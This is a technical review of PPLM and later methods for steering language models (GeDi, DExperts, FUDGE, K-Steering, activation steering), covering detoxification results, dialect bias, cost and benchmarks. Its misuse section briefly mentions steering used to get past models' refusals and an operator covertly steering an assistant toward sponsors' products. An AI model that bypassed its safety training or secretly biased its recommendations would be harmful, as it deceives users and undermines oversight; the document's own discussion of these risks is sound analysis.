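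A third test falls between the two. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) applied PPLM to a DeepMind model with 1.4 billion parameters. Over 25 continuations, the chance of toxic text fell from 0.44 to 0.25 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.87 to 0.76 on toxic ones. They also describe the wider rule for drawing tokens as their standard, so PPLM can evidently work on a larger model without the two advantages it had in the first study. However, the test was not independent, because Dathathri was one of the researchers. The team also tuned PPLM's settings for the model, and better tuning is a plausible reason why they found an effect and Liu and colleagues did not.

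Welbl and colleagues also had the unsteered model write up to four continuations and used a separate classifier to choose one. The classifier accepted the first continuation it scored as very unlikely to be toxic, or the least toxic of the four if none passed. This cut the chance of toxic output on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.05, far below PPLM's 0.25. Adding PPLM lowered it further, to 0.03. The separate classifier was a full language model fine-tuned on labelled comments, so it was much better at detecting toxicity than PPLM's single-layer classifier.

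### Side effects of steering away from toxicity

A toxicity classifier can also push a model away from harmless text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured how well GPT-2 medium predicted real tweets while PPLM steered it away from toxicity. Perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse, increased on toxic tweets, as intended. But it also rose by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English, the researchers' term for the dialect they compared with African-American English. On non-toxic tweets that mentioned minorities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", it rose by a factor of 4.3. It also rose disproportionately on tweets in African-American English, even though they had the same meaning as the White-aligned ones.

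Some of the general increase probably came from training the classifier on website comments and testing on tweets, but that would not explain why some groups fared worse than others. Xu and colleagues attributed the disparity to the labels in the training data. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so the names of these groups appear often in text labelled toxic. A classifier trained on such labels learns to associate the dialect and the names with toxicity, and PPLM then steers away from both. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in other detoxification methods that relied on the same kind of labels, which supports their explanation, but they did not test it directly by retraining on corrected labels.

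Crowdworkers compared each method's continuations of 100 half-tweets with those of unsteered GPT-2. PPLM's were less toxic but also less fluent. When the prompt was in African-American English, every method produced lower-quality text, and the models were especially likely to change the subject.

The same bias affects the automatic scores used in all three large toxicity tests. Welbl and colleagues checked Perspective's scores against human ratings, with at least three people judging each text. Both generally fell as detoxification became stronger, so the improvement was real. But after the strongest measures, raters judged most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. When a model was trained only on heavily filtered data, 30% of its texts that still scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". At that stage, a lower score may only mean that the model mentions gay people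 less often.

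## Running cost, successors and place in the field

PPLM runs the base model many times for every token. With a classifier, each update takes a forward pass, a second forward pass to look one token ahead, and a backward pass. Ten updates therefore take about thirty passes per token, compared with one for plain GPT-2.

Gehman and colleagues found that PPLM took 14 seconds to generate a continuation of up to 20 tokens, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. They therefore tested PPLM on fewer prompts, and with fewer continuations per prompt, than the other methods. At that speed, running the full test one continuation at a time would have taken about 400 days.

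In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) timed PPLM on the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The model took 0.060 seconds per token unsteered and 3.116 seconds with PPLM and ten updates, so a passage of 256 tokens took 13 minutes instead of 15 seconds. Their own method, GeDi, took 0.095 seconds per token, or 24 seconds for the passage. GeDi would still be roughly ten times faster than PPLM with the three updates that PPLM uses for word lists.

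Backward passes also take a lot of memory, because the computer must keep each layer's intermediate results until the gradient has passed back through that layer. In 2022, *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, by Wang, Ping and colleagues, reported that a model with 530 billion parameters needed 16 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each to generate text, and 280 for backward passes. They judged PPLM prohibitively expensive for commercial use, especially with large models. The 280 GPUs may include storage for the gradients of the weights, which training needs but PPLM does not, so PPLM might need fewer.

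PPLM also requires direct access to the model. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an online service that returned text and some token probabilities, so outside users could not run PPLM on it.

### Steering without gradients

The methods that overtook PPLM also keep the base model frozen, but they do not use gradients to steer it. Most adjust the model's output probabilities rather than its activations.

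GeDi uses a second, smaller language model as the judge. Like CTRL, this model learns to write text for a given control code, such as "positive" or "negative". At each step GeDi runs it twice on the text so far, once with the wanted code and once with the opposite code. For each candidate token w, Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the extended text belongs to the wanted class. If both classes are equally common, this is

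P(wanted | text + w) = P⁺(text + w) / [P⁺(text + w) + P⁻(text + w)]

where P⁺ and P⁻ are the text's probabilities under the two codes. GeDi multiplies this into the base model's prediction:

new probability of w ∝ p(w | text) × P(wanted | text + w)^ω

The exponent ω sets the strength of the steering. An ordinary classifier would have to run once for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 times per step. GeDi needs only two passes per step because it uses a language model as the classifier, and a language model assigns probabilities to all possible next tokens at once.

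Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge trained on film reviews gives "delightful" a probability of 0.010 under the positive code and 0.001 under the negative one, and gives "cinematic" 0.020 under both. If the text so far fits both codes equally well, the probability of the positive class is 0.91 for "delightful" and 0.50 for "cinematic". Raising these to the power ω = 5 gives multipliers of 0.62 and 0.03. The judge's bias towards film vocabulary cancels out, so only the difference in tone affects the result.

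Krause and colleagues tested this on 50 openings from books. When their judge wrote the continuations itself, it tended to produce film reviews. When it guided GPT-2, the text still read like a book, and annotators found its tone slightly better controlled than PPLM's. But the judge had 345 million parameters, as many as the base model in the original PPLM experiments. Training it for a new attribute could take up to a day on one GPU, while PPLM's word lists need no training.

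DExperts, the method that Liu and colleagues compared with PPLM, uses two extra models. One is an "expert" fine-tuned on text with the wanted attribute, and the other is an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on text with the unwanted one. The method combines their scores with the base model's:

steered probabilities = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the raw scores that the base model, the expert and the anti-expert give to each token, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The formula multiplies each token's original probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and then rescales. Liu and colleagues used α = 2 to reduce toxicity, so if the anti-expert gives a token four times the probability that the expert does, the token's original probability is divided by 16 before rescaling. In their example, the text so far is "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". A toxic model gives "her" a higher probability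 than "his" as the next word, which a list of offensive words would miss because neither word is offensive.

The experts can be much smaller than the base model and need little data. With about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one GPU, DExperts reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi did. It also worked on a small version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, using only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. In that test, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 fell from 0.515 to 0.111.

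FUDGE (2021) also reweights the next token, but its classifier predicts whether the finished text will have the attribute:

new probability of w ∝ p(w | text) × P(finished text has the attribute | text + w)

A classifier trained on unfinished texts can learn that reviews that open with a complaint sometimes end in praise. PPLM does not account for this because it evaluates only one token ahead.

*Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (Madotto, Ishii and colleagues, 2020) avoided running PPLM during conversations. Madotto and Dathathri, two of the paper's authors, had also worked on PPLM. The team used PPLM to generate chatbot responses in a given style, then trained adapters on those responses. Adapters are small modules inserted after each layer of the frozen model, and they added less than 1.5% to its parameters per style. Once the adapters were trained, the chatbot could respond without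 computing gradients.

The adapters did better than PPLM, which had produced their training data. Averaged over six styles and topics, an external classifier found the right attribute in 70% of the adapters' responses and 50% of PPLM's, and human judges also preferred the adapters on this measure. However, the adapters' responses were less varied and repeated a few stock words such as "horrible" and "wonderful". Madotto and colleagues report 0.123 seconds per token with adapters and 148.5 with PPLM. Their PPLM figure is nearly fifty times the one in *GeDi*, even though they used a smaller model, so the adapters were faster but the size of the speed-up is doubtful.

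Wang and colleagues went further and changed the model itself. They had a model with 1.3 billion parameters write 100,000 documents, kept the less toxic half and continued training on it. They compared this with DExperts and with the simple remedy of writing four texts and keeping the least toxic:

| Method | Prompts with a toxic text in 25 | Average accuracy on nine tasks | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|
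| Original model | 59% | 54.3% | Normal |
| Further training | 38% | 54.6% | Normal |
| Best of four | 39% | 54.3% | 4 times normal |
| DExperts | 18% | 46.2% | 3 times normal |

DExperts removed the most toxicity but damaged the model's other abilities and nearly doubled its perplexity on ordinary text, from 10.2 to 19.9. Wang and colleagues saw the same trend on the non-toxic part of the text, so worse prediction of toxic passages doesn't fully explain the increase.

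### PPLM and activation steering

Researchers now call it activation steering when they change a model's behaviour by editing its activations during generation. PPLM fits this description, but most later methods work more simply. The developer runs the model on texts with and without the attribute, averages the activations of each group and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a fixed vector z, which the developer adds to the activations at a chosen layer during generation:

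a′ = a + αz

Steering with a fixed direction takes one addition per token and no backward pass. PPLM calculates a new direction for each token, which takes far longer but can adapt to the text.

The two approaches are closely related mathematically. If a linear classifier scores the activations a directly as w·a + b, the gradient of the score is w for every text, so following it amounts to adding a fixed vector. PPLM's classifier is also a single layer, but PPLM changes the stored keys and values, which affect the classifier only through GPT-2's nonlinear layers. The gradient therefore changes with the text.

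K-Steering, which Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, designed to control several attributes at once, gets a changing direction more cheaply. It makes the classifier non-linear and attaches it directly to the activations it changes. The update is

a′ = a − α∇L(g(a))

where g is the classifier and L is its average score for the attributes to avoid minus its average score for the attributes wanted. Moving against the gradient of L raises the wanted scores, so the minus sign here does the same job as the plus sign in PPLM's update.

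| | PPLM | K-Steering |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Stored keys and values in all layers | The activations that one layer passes to the next |
| Classifier | Word list or single layer | Small network with two hidden layers |
| Path of the gradient | Back through the classifier and GPT-2 | Back through the classifier only |
| Number of steps | 3 to 10 per token | 1 in the main tests, up to 10 in others |
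| Protection of fluency | KL penalty and mixing with the unsteered prediction | Search for the greatest strength at which text stays coherent |

Oozeer and colleagues tested K-Steering on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using six conversational tones and ten debate styles. They measured how much steering raised the probability that a separate classifier, applied to the model's final layer, gave to the wanted attributes. K-Steering beat both rival methods in 13 of 15 comparisons, tied one and lost one. Steering toward one attribute raised its probability by between 0.17 and 0.56, but steering toward three at once produced a rise of only 0.07 to 0.09.

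The advantage is less certain in the text itself. For each of the 15 settings, the researchers took the combination of attributes where the classifier measured the largest difference between K-Steering and the fixed-vector method, and had a language model judge the output. The language model agreed with the classifier on the winner in only 10 settings. When both methods steered all layers at once, neither was clearly better.

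The papers document only a loose connection between PPLM and K-Steering. Oozeer and colleagues cite PPLM as an earlier case of control through the gradients of small classifiers, but they name as their main technical precursor a 2024 study by Kirch and colleagues that used such gradients to break models' safety training. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) makes a more direct link. It lists PPLM among the early works that computed a new steering vector for every query, and describes K-Steering as revisiting that approach. It also mentions studies from 2018 onwards that edited activations in other kinds of network, so PPLM did not invent the idea.

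A citation of PPLM is weak evidence that a fixed-vector method descends from it. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) credits PPLM with "contrastive addition", the technique of subtracting average activations, which PPLM does not use. Resemblance is even weaker evidence. ODESteer, a 2026 method, follows the gradient of a learned non-linear function through activation space in several steps, much as PPLM takes several steps per token. But *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ODESteer and 22 other methods without citing PPLM. PPLM's influence is clearest in older work. The adapters were trained on its output, and GeDi and DExperts used it as the baseline to improve on.

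### How developers steer models now

Developers today mostly steer models by training and then prompting them. Skifstad and colleagues describe fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, as one of the main ways to make models safe. OpenAI tried this approach on GPT-2 in 2019. Yang and colleagues describe prompting and fine-tuning as the widely used means of control. Users can ask a model trained to follow instructions for a cheerful ending to "The food is awful", which was not possible with GPT-2.

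Prompting also outscored single-vector steering methods on AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025. AxBench tests whether a method can work a given concept into answers to unrelated instructions. It covers 500 concepts and scores each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent answer that ignores the instruction gets zero. On the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, prompting scored 1.075, the best single-vector method in the original study scored 0.630, and a fixed vector made by subtracting averages scored 0.322.

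Heyman and Vandeputte narrowed this gap by studying how a prompt changes a model's activations. They found large changes at some tokens and hardly any at others, whereas fixed-vector methods usually steer with the same strength at every token. They trained small modules to imitate this uneven pattern, and the best version scored 1.120 on the same test, slightly higher than prompting.

Yang and colleagues then measured a wider range of side effects, including changes in mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. They compared 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, and every activation-steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall. On the smaller model, Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.31 points out of 2, compared with 0.96 for prompting, but lowered the relevance of answers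 by 0.48 points, compared with 0.11. Steering still has an adjustable strength, which a prompt lacks, and some users may accept less relevant answers for a stronger effect. Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the trade-off could differ in larger ones.

Steering open models away from toxic text has improved a great deal. Skifstad and colleagues first estimate how a change in one layer affects the later ones. Like PPLM, their method uses derivatives of the base model, but it calculates them once in advance and reuses them for every token. It then measures how far the current activations fall short of a target and pushes them only as far as needed. On 1,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, the method cut the share of toxic continuations from 5.14% to 0.12% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about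 66%, and perplexity rose from 6.7 to 8.4. A simpler fixed-vector method cut toxicity to 0.56% but reduced the MMLU score to 48%.

These are percentages of single continuations, whereas the GPT-2 figures are based on prompts, so the two are not comparable. Skifstad and colleagues also left prompting out of the toxicity comparison, so their results show that steering can remove most of the remaining toxicity with little downside, but not that it does so better than an instruction would.

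### Misuse

Reversing the sign of PPLM's update against toxicity would steer the model towards toxic text. *Plug and Play Language Models* acknowledges that nearly the same mechanism could produce more toxic language, but concludes that the work would do more good than harm.

Even in 2020, PPLM was not the only way to make a model produce toxic text. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's training on toxic text, and the chance of a toxic continuation from a harmless prompt rose from 0.47 to 0.77. PPLM removed the need to retrain the model. Later steering methods can also be used either to reduce harmful output or to produce it. Kirch and colleagues used classifier gradients to get past models' refusals, and Skifstad and colleagues tested their own method both for that purpose and for reducing toxicity. An attacker using any of these steering methods needs access to the model's activations,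 which anyone has with a downloadable model but only the operator has with a hosted one.

The operator could also misuse that access. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) considers a company that steers its assistant without telling users, for example by making a sponsor's product slightly more likely to appear in recommendations. Camargo lists PPLM among the methods cited as evidence that the technology is mature, but the computation it requires makes it a poor choice for a service with many users. Changing the output probabilities directly or adding a hidden instruction would require much less computation.

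Camargo's central argument is that outside testers who see only a model's outputs could detect such a bias but could not tell whether it came from training or from steering. Suppose a model gives each possible next token w the probability P(w), and the company wants Q(w) instead. Adding log[Q(w)/P(w)] to each token's raw score produces exactly Q, as long as P is positive wherever Q is. A model trained to predict Q would give the same outputs without steering.

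The proof is sound but applies only to testers who have no other information. If the company has published the model's weights, testers can run the model themselves and compare the outputs. Camargo also suggests attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software produced an answer. The paper presents undisclosed steering as technically feasible and gives no evidence that any company does it.
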